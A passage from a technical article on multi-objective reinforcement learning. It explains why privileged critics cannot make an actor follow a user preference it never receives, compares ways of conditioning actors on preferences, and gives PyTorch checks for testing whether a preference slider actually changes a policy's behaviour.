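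Both networks received the goal of each episode. The critic got it as a state and the actor got it as a picture of the block in its target position, so the actor always had the information that defined success. Each image also showed virtually the whole workspace with nothing blocking the view, as Baisero and Amato (2022) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. The actor therefore had the same facts as the critic in a less convenient format.

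A hidden preference has a closer parallel in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* by Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017). They trained an arm to push a puck to a target while randomising 95 physical parameters, including the puck's friction and the table's height. Most of these stayed fixed for a whole episode, as a sampled preference does. Their "omniscient critic" received the parameters, but the actor didn't, and nobody could have read them off the real robot and given them to the actor. The actor received the target position, and its memory allowed it to infer the friction from how far the puck slid after a push.

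### A preference as a hidden part of the state

The puck task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the actor does not see the full state. The actor chooses actions based on the history $h$, the sequence of past observations and actions. Its belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given $h$.

A preference $w$ fits this framework if the full state is the pair $(s,w)$ and the actor observes only $s$. Formally, $w$ then has the same status as the puck's friction.

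The difference lies in what each quantity affects. Friction, written $\mu$ here, affects how the puck moves, so Bayes' rule gives a belief that improves with every push:

$$p(\mu \mid h_t) \propto p(\mu)\prod_{k<t} P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,\mu).$$

A preference affects only the reward. The same pressure on the brake stops the car in the same distance whoever is sitting in it, so none of the transition probabilities contains $w$. The product cancels out and leaves

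$$p(w \mid h_t) = p(w).$$

The actor's belief about the user never changes, however long its memory is, so the best it can do is optimize for the mean preference.

A designer can safely withhold information from the actor if the actor can infer it from what it observes. If it can't, withholding the information is harmless only when the best action doesn't depend on it. The actor can infer a user's preference only if it observes the user's reactions or some other sign of what the user wants.

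Researchers who treat a person's aims as hidden state generally give the agent some evidence of those aims. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) assumes that the robot's environment is fully known and only the user's goal is hidden. The robot updates its belief about the goal from the user's control inputs. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the hidden quantity is a weight vector over flight features such as price and carrier. The agent updates its estimate of the weights each time the user asks for a flight, then uses it to choose among flights it hasn't seen before.

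Work on training language models from human feedback uses the same interpretation. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) lets a person's internal state change during a conversation and gives the agent feedback that depends on the person's satisfaction. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the user's beliefs and goals as hidden state, and text and clicks as observations. The actor in the hypothetical car receives no comparable feedback or observations.

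### A critic needs the history as well as the state

Giving a critic privileged information can bias the policy gradient. For an actor with memory, the gradient requires the value of a history, $V(h)$. Several robotics methods used the value of a state, $V(s)$, instead, which Baisero and Amato show generally introduces bias.

Their proof compares two histories that lead to the same belief about the state but make the actor behave differently from then on, so the two histories have different values. Averaging $V(s)$ over the belief gives the same number for both, so that average must be wrong for at least one of them. For an actor with memory, $V(s)$ is often not even well defined, because a state without a time step does not determine how likely each past history is.

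They recommend a critic that receives both. The history determines what the actor will do next and the state determines how the environment will respond, so the average over the belief is exactly right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big] = V(h).$$

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each configuration. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent comes to a fork with a good side and a bad side, and it must first visit a priest to find out which is which. Only the critic with both inputs led to a solution. The critic with only the state gave the same value at the fork whether or not the agent had visited the priest, so it could not credit the visit. This state-only critic was competitive on one of the eight tasks, and on the others it failed, became unstable or led to worse behaviour.

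A critic $V(s,w)$ avoids this bias if the actor has no memory. Such an actor's only input is the state $s$, so $s$ determines its behaviour and the critic doesn't need the history. If the actor has a memory and its input includes users' reactions, the critic needs the history as well as $w$.

### What an unchanged gradient implies

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extend the result from the full state to any signal $i_t$ whose distribution depends on the current state. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the gradient with the privileged signal equals the ordinary policy gradient:

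$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(h_t,i_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big] = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta).$$

The proof starts from the ordinary gradient, which uses $Q(h,a)$, the average of $Q(h,i,a)$ over the signals $i$ that could accompany the history $h$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ doesn't depend on the signal, so averaging over signals before or after multiplying by this factor gives the same result.

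A preference $w$ satisfies the theorem's assumptions. It is part of the full state $(s,w)$, so a signal that reports $w$ depends only on that state. The weighted reward is bounded if each objective's reward is bounded and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The actor chooses its action without $w$, as the theorem requires. Hindsight relabelling of preferences would break the assumptions, because the relabelled preference depends on the actor's later actions. The theorem also concerns exact values, which a trained critic only approximates.

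Ebi and colleagues conclude that training with and without the signal optimises the same objective and has the same stationary points. The choice of signal mainly changes the variance of the value estimates. Under this theorem, designers who want a robot to behave as well as possible from camera images can use the simulator's extra information in training without distorting that goal.

The same guarantee explains why the method fails when the missing information is a preference. The objective $J(\pi_\theta)$ covers only policies that do not receive $w$, so its optimum is still the single behaviour for the mean preference. More training or a larger or more accurate critic can bring the actor closer to that behaviour, but moving the slider will still not change what the actor does.

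Baisero and Amato write that, in theory, the critic could receive any state sampled from the actor's belief instead of the true state, with the same bias and variance. They therefore doubt that the true state helps by supplying information that the values would otherwise lack, and suggest that it is a useful feature that makes the critic easier to train. With a hidden preference, the actor's belief is the distribution from which training draws $w$. A designer could give the critic the weights of another person chosen at random, and with exact action-values the actor's expected update would be the same.

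### How privileged critics speed up learning

If the gradient is the same, a privileged critic can help only by improving the gradient estimate. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) identify one source of this benefit in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They study linear critics and an actor that uses an agent state $z$, a summary of the history such as the last few observations. Two histories with different beliefs can have the same summary, a problem they call aliasing.

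For a critic that sees only $z$ and the action, the root-mean-square error has the bound

$$\text{critic error} \;\leq\; \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ shrinks with the number of critic updates $K$, in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$. The approximation term $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ reflects how well a linear function can fit the true values. The critic uses its own estimate of the return from $m$ steps ahead, and $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ reflects the difference between the situations it samples and those it reaches $m$ steps later. The aliasing term is

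$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\| \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km} - b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}} \,\Big|\, Z_0=\cdot\Big]\Big\|_d ,$$

where $b$ is the belief given the full history, $\hat b$ is the belief given only the summary, and TV stands for total variation, a distance between probability distributions. The outer norm averages over the situations and actions that the critic samples.

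A critic that also receives the true state has no aliasing term. The same thing happens in their bound for the actor:

$$(1-\gamma)\min_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] \leq \varepsilon_{\text{nac}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} + \overline{C}_\infty\big(\varepsilon_{\text{actor}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{grad}} + 2\sqrt{6}\,\bar\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$ is another sum of differences between $\hat b$ and $b$, and it is zero when the critic receives the state. The bar over $\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}$ means the critic error is averaged over training. The terms $\varepsilon_{\text{nac}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}$ shrink with more updates, and the constant $\overline{C}_\infty$ is finite if the policies in training visit everything that the best policy visits.

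The benchmark $\pi^*$ in this bound is the best policy that acts on $z$. If every error term went to zero, an actor without the preference would become the best possible actor without it. The bound doesn't include the value gap.

If nothing reveals the hidden preference $w$, the terms that the privileged critic removes are already zero. The history contains no information about $w$, so an actor loses none by discarding the history, and $\hat b$ equals $b$ if $z$ includes the current state. Aliasing matters when the history contains information about $w$ that the actor's summary loses, as when an actor observes users' reactions but soon stops retaining them.

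Conditioning the critic on $w$ can worsen another term in the bound, the residual $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$, which measures how closely the actor's features can match the critic's advantages. Those features depend only on $z$ and the action. Suppose two equally likely users have the preferences $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the actor chooses once among the three actions from the earlier example. At the uniform policy where the algorithm starts, the advantage of A is $+0.47$ for one user and $-0.53$ for the other. No function of the action alone can match both, which leaves a residual of 0.41. A critic without $w$ produces the average advantages, which a simple actor can match exactly, so its residual is zero. This analysis therefore gives no reason to expect that conditioning the critic on $w$ will speed up training here, although a looser bound doesn't prove that learning is slower.

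Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, ask how many training episodes privileged information can save. Their result requires that observations distinguish between beliefs. If $\mathbb{O}$ is the matrix of observation probabilities in each state, then some $\kappa > 0$ must satisfy, for all beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\big\|\mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b'\big\|_1 \;\geq\; \kappa\,\|b-b'\|_1 .$$

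Under this condition, their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the problem. Earlier algorithms without privileged information needed a quasi-polynomial number, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The computing time remains quasi-polynomial.

Cai and colleagues' algorithm uses the simulator's states to learn an approximate belief function and averages the critic's values over that belief before each actor update. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the ordinary asymmetric algorithm needs a super-polynomial number of episodes in the worst case. The ordinary algorithm does little computation per episode, so it needs many episodes to solve a problem that requires a lot of computation.

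A hidden preference fails the observability condition completely, because two beliefs that differ only about $w$ predict the same observations, which makes $\kappa$ zero. If the actor instead received a fresh signal at every step that was right 70% of the time about which of two kinds of user it was serving, $\kappa$ would be 0.4. If the signal were right 55% of the time, $\kappa$ would be 0.1. The memory length the guarantee requires grows with $\kappa^{-4}$, so it would be about 256 times longer for the weaker signal.

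### Two users and ten rounds

An actor now serves one of these two users for ten rounds and chooses A, B or C in each. The first user gets 1 from A and nothing from B, the second gets the reverse, and both get 0.6 from C.

If the actor receives neither the preference nor any reaction, it should always choose C, which earns 6.0. Memory would not help, because it would contain only the actor's own choices.

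If the actor has a memory and sees how the user reacts, it can try A in the first round. It then repeats A if the user liked it and switches to B if not. The first user gets 10 and the second gets 9, for an average of 9.5.

| What the actor receives | Best strategy | User (1, 0) | User (0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither preference nor reactions | C every time | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reactions, with a memory | A once, then whichever of A and B suits the user | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
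| The preference | The user's favourite every time | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These figures are the same whether or not the critic receives $w$. A well-designed privileged critic may help the second actor find its strategy sooner, as happened in the Heaven-Hell tasks.

Trying A in the first round earns 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than C, but the actor then earns 0.4 more than C would in every later round. After two rounds it is already ahead, with a total of 1.5 compared with 1.2. An actor that learns from reactions stays 0.5 behind the fully informed actor however long the interaction lasts, while the actor that always picks C falls another 0.4 behind in each round. The loss from the trial falls entirely on the second user. In the car, this could mean that the actor brakes hard once, with a carsick passenger on board, to learn their preference.

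Real reactions are less reliable. If 80% of reactions correctly show whether the user liked A, an actor that commits to A or B after one reaction earns $0.5 + 9 \times 0.8 = 7.7$. At 60%, committing this early earns 5.9, slightly less than always choosing C, so the actor would have to combine several reactions before deciding.

The game also shows how a critic that receives $w$ but not the history can mislead an actor that has a memory. Such a critic gives the second round the same value whatever happened in the first. If the actor's update adds the reward from one round to the critic's estimate for the rest, A appears to be worth 0.5 plus that estimate, and C 0.6 plus the same estimate. Training therefore steers the actor away from trying A, which would have led to more reward overall. An exact critic for the best strategy, given the history as well, values A at 9.5 and C at 9.1. C's value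 is that high because the actor could still try A in the second round.

Learning from reactions makes sense when nobody can give the actor the information it needs, such as the friction of the real puck or the thruster faults in the spacecraft example. It can also help when users can't describe their own preferences. With a working slider, the information is available before the first round, and an actor that receives it earns the full 10.

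### Imitating a teacher that receives the preference

Instead of a privileged critic, designers sometimes train a privileged teacher, a full policy with access to the hidden information, and then train a student to copy its actions without that access. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns the teacher's average:

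$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid o\big].$$

The average is over all states $s$ that produce the student's observation $o$. With a hidden preference, this gives the same kind of mixture that weighted regression produced earlier. In the ten-round game, the teacher always chooses A for one user and B for the other. A student that sees no reactions chooses A half the time and B half the time, and earns 5.0. This is worse than the 6.0 from reinforcement learning without the preference, because the teacher never demonstrates C.

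The loss can be much larger. In Poisoned Doors, an example from Weihs and colleagues, one door needs a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher receives information about which is which. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher picks at random among the three without a code and averages $-2/3$, when it could have got 1 by learning the code. Further reinforcement learning may not fix this, since the student would have to abandon what it copied and then find a long code by chance.

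A student that sees reactions and remembers them can do better. If its training data include histories it produced, it picks A or B at random in the first round and copies the teacher correctly from then on, earning 9.5. This works only because the teacher's actions reveal the preference. In a Heaven-Hell task, a teacher that already has the answer would have no reason to visit the priest, so a student copying it would not learn to visit either.

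According to Cai and colleagues, copying is efficient if the history determines the hidden state exactly at every step. They show that without this condition, the student can remain worse than the best policy available to it, even with unlimited data. The ten-round game violates the condition in the first round and satisfies it once the actor has tried A or B. Pinto and colleagues also trained a student to copy an expert with full state access, using data from the student's own attempts. On the real robot, the student picked up the block in three of five attempts and failed every attempt at the other two tasks. They suggest that copying may fail when the expert depends on information missing from the images.

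Weihs and colleagues' ADVISOR method imitates selectively. An auxiliary actor tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student mostly imitates where this prediction succeeds and mostly learns from reward where it fails. In their experiments, ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two. In the ten-round game without reactions, ADVISOR could raise the student's earnings from 5.0 to 6.0 by letting it discover C. To earn more, the student would need reactions or the preference itself as an input.

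## Giving the preference to the actor

The most direct way to make an actor follow a preference $w$ is to give it $w$ as an input, both in training and in use. The critic and the weighted advantage then have to use the same $w$, because the actor learns how to respond to that input only from the rewards paired with it.

### The training procedure

These steps follow D³PO, the version of PPO that Ambadkar and colleagues developed:

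1. Draw $w$ at the start of each episode and keep it until the episode ends.
2. Give the actor $(s, w)$ at every step and sample the action from $\pi(a \mid s, w)$.
3. Store $w$ with each transition, alongside the state, the action and the reward vector.
4. Give the critic $(s, w)$ and train it to predict one unweighted return per objective.
5. Compute an advantage for each objective, and use the stored $w$ to weight the advantages or the losses.
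6. After training, pass the user's weights to the actor through the same input and on the same scale.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A batch of experience usually spans several episodes, so it contains several preferences. Suppose a batch holds eight episodes of equal length, and the code weights every advantage by the most recent $w$. Only an eighth of the data then has the right weights. The weights on the rest have nothing to do with what the actor received, so they average out to the mean preference. An actor that receives $w$ therefore trains for

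$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,w + \tfrac{7}{8}\,\bar{w}.$$

If training draws the weights uniformly over two objectives, it treats a user who cares only about the first one as having weights (0.56, 0.44). In the earlier three-action example, a user needs a weight above 0.6 on one objective to prefer A or B to C, so the actor would learn to pick C for everyone, even though it receives the preference at every step.

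Off-policy methods such as TD3 can reuse a transition under a preference other than the one from the original episode, because they store reward vectors. MOME-P2C, the method in *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity*, draws a new $w$ for every transition it samples from stored experience. This works because the actor, the critic and the weighted reward all use the same $w$, and because the draw doesn't depend on what happened in the transition.

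### Why the critic needs the preference too

Ambadkar and colleagues pointed out that a conditioned actor's future returns depend on $w$ even before any weighting. A two-step example shows the problem with conditioning only the actor.

In the first step, the actor chooses between X and Y. Y ends the episode with a reward of (0.6, 0.6). X leads to a second choice, between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half the users care only about the first objective and half only about the second. The best actor conditioned on the preference chooses X and then the reward each user prefers, so every user gets a value of 1.

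A critic without $w$ has a single estimate of the return after X for all users. Half the users go on to collect (1, 0) and half collect (0, 1), so the estimate is (0.5, 0.5). Weighted by either user's preference, this comes to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from Y, so the actor learns to choose Y for everyone. Having one output per objective doesn't help, because each output is an average over both kinds of user. A conditioned critic predicts (1, 0) for the first kind and (0, 1) for the second, so X is correctly worth 1 to both.

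PPO is less vulnerable to this error. Ambadkar and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which blends collected rewards with the critic's predictions. With the blending parameter at 0.95, a common setting, the estimate for X would be $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.975$, and the actor would choose it. But this protection weakens for later rewards. Without discounting, a reward 14 steps ahead has a direct weight of $0.95^{14}$, or 0.49, and the critic's predictions make up the rest. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 14 steps is 1.4 seconds.

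### Where the preference enters the network

The simplest design is concatenation, which appends $w$ to the list of numbers that describe the state. The first layer then computes

$$W_s s + W_w w + b,$$

where $W_s$ and $W_w$ are the weights on the two parts of the input and $b$ is the bias. At this layer, the preference shifts each neuron's input by an amount that is the same in every state. The nonlinear layers that follow can turn this shift into different changes in different states. A purely linear policy couldn't do this. If a comfort preference made it steer a little further left on one bend, it would steer further left by the same amount everywhere.

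Concatenating the preference vector with the state adds few parameters to the actor. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues, 2024) uses a policy with 21,512 parameters for a simulated four-legged robot, and two extra inputs to its first layer of 128 neurons add only 256. However, a short preference vector can have little influence at the start of training when the state is large. The paper's simulated humanoid has 245 state inputs. If all inputs have a similar scale and similar initial weights, two preference inputs would account for less than 1% of the variation in what each first-layer neuron receives.

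A merge network gives the preference more influence by processing $s$ and $w$ in separate layers before combining them. It can join the two sets of features or multiply them. Multiplication lets the preference scale each feature, so a feature that matters only to hurried passengers can have almost no effect for others.

A multi-body network has more than one stack of layers, for example one for the actor and one for the critic. If each stack has its own $w$ input, the critic's training can't disturb the actor's features. However, both stacks have to learn to extract features from the state.

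In a hypernetwork, a second network takes $w$ and outputs the actor's weights, so the preference can change every layer. This is the most flexible design and usually the largest. Even a single linear layer would need 64,536 parameters to produce all 21,512 parameters of the four-legged robot's policy from two preference weights.

Concatenation is a sensible default, used by both Surmann and colleagues' driving policy and the conditioned actor in MOME-P2C. The other designs are worth trying if the actor barely responds to the preference.

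### Shared layers and a wiring check

As noted earlier, an actor that shares its first layers with the critic may or may not receive $w$, depending on where $w$ joins the network. Call the shared layers $f$, the actor's own layers $g$ and the critic's own layers $c$. The two possible arrangements are:

| | Shared features | Action | Critic's estimate | Does $w$ reach the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
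| $w$ enters the shared layers | $h = f(s, w)$ | $g(h)$ | $c(h)$ | Yes |
| $w$ enters the critic's branch | $h = f(s)$ | $g(h)$ | $c(h, w)$ | No |

The two arrangements can differ by one line of code, and both train without errors. Some implementations also block the actor's gradients from reaching the shared layers. With those gradients blocked, the preference still reaches the action in the first arrangement, but only the critic's loss determines how the shared layers represent it.

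A short check catches most of these mistakes. With two objectives, in PyTorch:

```python
w_a = torch.tensor([1.0, 0.0]).expand(len(s), 2)
w_b = torch.tensor([0.0, 1.0]).expand(len(s), 2)

# compare action means or logits, not sampled actions
assert (actor(s, w_a) - actor(s, w_b)).abs().max() > 1e-6
assert (critic(s, w_a) - critic(s, w_b)).abs().max() > 1e-6

# the actor's input must match the weights on its advantages
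assert torch.equal(batch.w_actor, batch.w_advantage)
```

Here `s` is a batch of real states. The first assertion fails for the hypothetical car with the dead slider, and the last one catches the batch error described above. The check compares the parameters of the action distribution because sampled actions would differ by chance even if the actor ignored $w$. Some implementations initialize the actor's final layer to zero, which makes its output the same for every input before training, so the check should then run after a few updates.

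The team should run the first assertion again on the exported file, since a preference can get lost between training and deployment. For example, tests on the training code would not catch a wrapper that always fills in the mean preference. Passing the assertion shows only that $w$ can affect the action, and a difference of 0.00001 in steering angle would be enough to pass.

### Removing the input from the actor

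Faldor and colleagues came close to testing a conditioned critic with an unconditioned actor. Their method belongs to quality-diversity optimisation, which builds an archive of policies that each do a task in a different way. A descriptor records how a policy behaves, for example where the robot ends up or how often each foot touches the ground. The archive has 1,024 cells, and each cell holds the best policy found for one region of descriptors.

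The full method gives a target descriptor $d'$ to both the actor and the critic, while the ablation gives it only to the critic. The researchers ran both versions on seven simulated locomotion tasks, with 20 random seeds and one million policy evaluations per run. Their main measure, the QD score, adds up the performance of every policy in the archive. The ablation scored significantly lower on all seven tasks ($p < 10^{-4}$). The researchers report the size of the differences only in plots.

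*MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (Faldor and Flageat, 2023) presents an earlier version of the method, for which the ablation results are less clear-cut. Removing the actor's input lowered the score on three of four tasks ($p < 0.05$) but made no significant difference on the fourth, where a two-legged robot walks forward.

It may seem odd that the actor's input matters to this score, because the archived policies receive only the state. The explanation lies in how the critic learns. Leaving out some added noise, its training target is

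$$y = S(d,d')\,r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s',\, \pi(s' \mid d') \,\big|\, d'\big),$$

where $d$ is the descriptor the robot achieved and $S$ is a similarity that shrinks the reward when the robot misses its target. The target value includes the action that the actor would take next. If the actor doesn't receive $d'$, it takes the same action for every target. The critic then learns how well the robot would reach each target with an actor that ignores them all, and its gradients become worse guides for the archived policies. This complements Ambadkar and colleagues' argument: when the critic depends on the actor's future actions, conditioning only the critic can damage the critic as well.

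In the 2024 version, the actor also affects the archive by supplying new policies. The conditioned actor contributes 64 of the 256 new policies in every generation, each for a different random target, while an unconditioned actor has only one to contribute. The 2024 ablation therefore probably combines the damage to the critic with the loss of these varied policies. That may be why walking forward showed a difference in 2024 but not in 2023, though the two versions differ in other ways too.

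Performance suffered in 2023 on the tasks where different targets require conflicting actions. In these tasks the robot has to reach points all over a plane while using little energy, so an actor that isn't given a target does best by standing still. The targets conflict less when the task is walking forward, and Faldor and Flageat note that methods without descriptor input already did well on that task. This fits the earlier result that the value gap is small when one policy suits most preferences.

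These ablations are only indirect evidence about preferences, because a descriptor specifies a behaviour to achieve, while $w$ specifies how much each reward counts. The QD score also measures the archive, not the actor, so it doesn't measure how much value a user would lose when moving a slider has no effect. The experiments do show that an unconditioned actor can make training worse even when the critic receives all the information.

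### When unconditioned policies are the right design

MOME-P2C avoids the averaging problem, as described earlier, by fixing one preference for each unconditioned policy's update. For a stored policy $\pi_\theta$ and a chosen $w$, each gradient step is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a\, w \cdot Q(s,a,w)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\big].$$

The expectation is taken over states but not preferences. The archive can hold 6,400 policies (up to 50 in each of 128 cells), and a user would choose among them by their returns.

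The stored policies therefore don't need to match the preferences used to update them. The algorithm keeps a policy if no other policy in its cell dominates it in actual returns. If an update aimed at comfort produces a good fast policy, the archive can store it for its speed.

The update is approximate because the critic estimates value as if the conditioned actor chose every action after the first. MOME-P2C therefore still needs a conditioned actor during training, even though the archived policies are unconditioned.

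The method had a significantly higher main score than every baseline on four of six simulated robot tasks ($p < 0.02$) and matched the previous best method on the other two. The benefit of aiming at intermediate trade-offs is less certain. A variant that updated each policy for one objective at a time was sometimes worse than the full method and sometimes statistically no different, though the results favoured the variant on a two-legged walking task.

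Both MOME-P2C and Faldor and colleagues' method also turn their conditioned actor into ordinary unconditioned policies and add these to the archive. With a fixed preference, the first layer becomes

$$W_s s + (W_w w + b).$$

The part in brackets is now a constant, so it can replace the old bias. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 0.1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.3 on the two preference inputs. For $w = (0.25, 0.75)$, its new bias is $0.1 + 0.2 - 0.225 = 0.075$. Without further training, the resulting actor takes only the state as input and acts exactly as the conditioned actor would with that preference.

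This is a convenient way to export a policy for a product with one fixed setting, or with a few named modes that each have their own file, but it would be wrong for a car with a preference slider.

### When a conditioned actor gives everyone the same behaviour

An actor conditioned on the preference can still fail to respond to it. Faldor and Flageat compared their conditioned actor with the archive it was supposed to reproduce. In units of $10^5$, the actor scored 8.3 against the archive's 8.7 on one task and 7.0 against 7.2 on another, but only 0.96 against 6.5 on a six-legged robot. They suspect that TD3 performed poorly there because of the larger number of state and action dimensions.

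Ambadkar and colleagues attribute poor responses in multi-objective training to two problems. One is conflict between the objectives' learning signals. They found that these signals often agree early in training, because staying upright and moving forward helps with most objectives. The conflict grows later, and on the harder tasks the gradients of two objectives often point in opposing directions in 30% to 55% of steps. The actor may therefore learn the same behaviour for all preferences before using the preference would help much.

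Most PPO-based methods add up the weighted advantages before clipping. When objectives conflict, the advantages partly cancel, which removes up to 65% of their total size by Ambadkar and colleagues' measure. D³PO instead applies the weights after clipping.

The cancellation figure overstates the problem because trade-offs require some cancellation. Suppose a user weights two objectives equally and an action has advantages of +1 and −0.8. The weighted sum is +0.1, so the action should become slightly more likely. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that D³PO's gradient is the same as the weighted sum's until clipping takes effect.

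The methods differ once the action's probability has risen past PPO's clipping limit. Ordinary PPO then stops updating on this sample. D³PO drops only the objective with the positive advantage, while the other still pushes the probability down with a weight of 0.4. In this case, clipping each objective separately restrains increases in the probability of actions that the objectives disagree about.

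The second problem is that nothing in the usual loss directly penalises an actor for ignoring the preference. D³PO adds a diversity term that compares the actor's behaviour under $w$ and a nearby preference $w'$:

$$\big(\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,w)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,w')\big) - \alpha\,\|w-w'\|_1\big)^2.$$

The term is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in preference. For example, the preferences (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45) differ by 0.1 in total, so with $\alpha = 1$ the KL divergence should also be 0.1. If the actor draws its steering angle from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the average angle should shift by about 0.45 standard deviations.

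Ambadkar and colleagues removed each part in turn, with a reduced budget of 1.5 million steps. The table gives the hypervolume, in units of $10^5$:

| Task | Full D³PO | Weights applied before clipping | No diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.76 | 1.50 | 2.32 |
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Ant | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.86 |

On the humanoid, both reduced versions collapsed to a single trade-off, so their sparsity (the average distance between neighbouring solutions) was zero, which would normally count as a perfect score. The evidence for the diversity term comes mainly from this task. The term helps much less on the other tasks, and on Ant the difference is within the variation between runs.

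The weight on the diversity term hardly matters there, as long as it isn't zero. Weights from 0.01 to 1 gave hypervolumes between 3.72 and 3.76. The target difference $\alpha$ matters more. Setting it to zero rewards the actor for behaving identically under nearby preferences, and the hypervolume fell to 2.50. Setting it to 10 gave 3.20, probably because the diversity term started to outweigh the task.

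The diversity term doesn't distinguish useful differences from harmful ones. It would penalise a car for driving the same way under two preferences on an empty straight road, even if that were best for both passengers. Braking harder for the passenger who wanted comfort would also satisfy it. Only the reward part of the loss trains the actor to change in the right direction.

### When relabelling narrows the preferences

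Hindsight relabelling, which replaces the requested preference with the trade-off the agent achieved, can harm a preference-conditioned actor by changing which preferences the critic trains on. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tested relabelling with four off-policy algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. It reduced performance in 19 of the 36 combinations, by as much as four standard deviations, improved it in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16.

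Part of the initial harm came from a simple error in the usual formula, which sets negative achievements to zero before turning them into weights. An energy cost is always negative, so a relabelled preference could never put weight on saving energy. This made 86% to 100% of relabelled preferences useless in tasks with such costs. Rescaling each objective fixed the error, and the harm disappeared on one version of the four-legged robot. The 19 harmful cases are those that remained after the fix.

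The remaining harm comes from the critic getting little training on preferences outside the narrow range the agent achieved. When a user later asks for one of those preferences, the actor has learned from a critic that was never accurate for it.

The researchers counted a preference as abandoned if its utility was more than 10% lower with relabelling than under normal training. In the harmed cases, an average of 69% of all preferences met this criterion. A designer might not notice this from the training curves, because a critic can fit a narrow range of preferences very well. The critic's prediction error was smaller on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations.

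In a more detailed test on a one-legged hopping robot, relabelling half the transitions did no measurable harm. Relabelling three-quarters reduced performance by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them reduced it by 3.5 standard deviations. Keeping the original preferences on a minority of transitions was therefore enough to maintain coverage.

The proposed repair is to mix the two preferences:

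$$w_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,w_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,w_{\text{achieved}}.$$

If every episode achieves (1, 0), full relabelling turns every request into (1, 0). With mixing, a request for (0, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.75) and a request for (1, 0) stays the same, so three-quarters of the original range remains. Without tuning for each task, the same formula restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 harmed cases and reduced the abandoned share from 69% to 6%. It also kept the benefit in the one case where relabelling had helped, but it worsened one case that relabelling had not affected. The tests covered only simulated control tasks with two or three objectives.

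Basaklar and colleagues' form of relabelling avoids this problem. It also assigns new preferences to stored transitions, but it draws them independently of what the agent achieved, so repeatedly achieving the same trade-off can't narrow the range of preferences in training.

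## Testing whether a policy responds to the preference

A team can often discover within a minute that a preference slider has no effect by checking whether the deployed network takes the preference $w$ as an input. If it does, the team still needs to test whether changing $w$ changes the actions, whether the outcomes move in the intended direction, and whether users benefit. Each of these checks takes more simulation than the one before, so it makes sense to run them in that order.

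### Is the preference an input?

Surmann and colleagues' driving actor has 154 state inputs and 4 inputs for the style weights, so the exported file should take 158 numbers. If it takes only 154, the actor doesn't receive the style weights, and moving the slider that sets them cannot change how it drives.

A network can pass this check and still receive the wrong numbers. The slider may send values from 0 to 100 to a network that was trained on values from 0 to 1. The software may also send the weights in the wrong order, so that the comfort weight goes into the input meant for the speed weight. The car then responds to the slider in the wrong direction. Logging the network's input while someone moves the slider reveals both mistakes.

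### Same state, different preferences

The next test repeats the earlier wiring check, but measures how much the action distributions differ instead of only whether they do. With a few discrete actions, the tester can add up the sizes of the differences in each action's probability. With a steering angle, the tester can divide the difference between the two average angles by the spread of the policy's angles.

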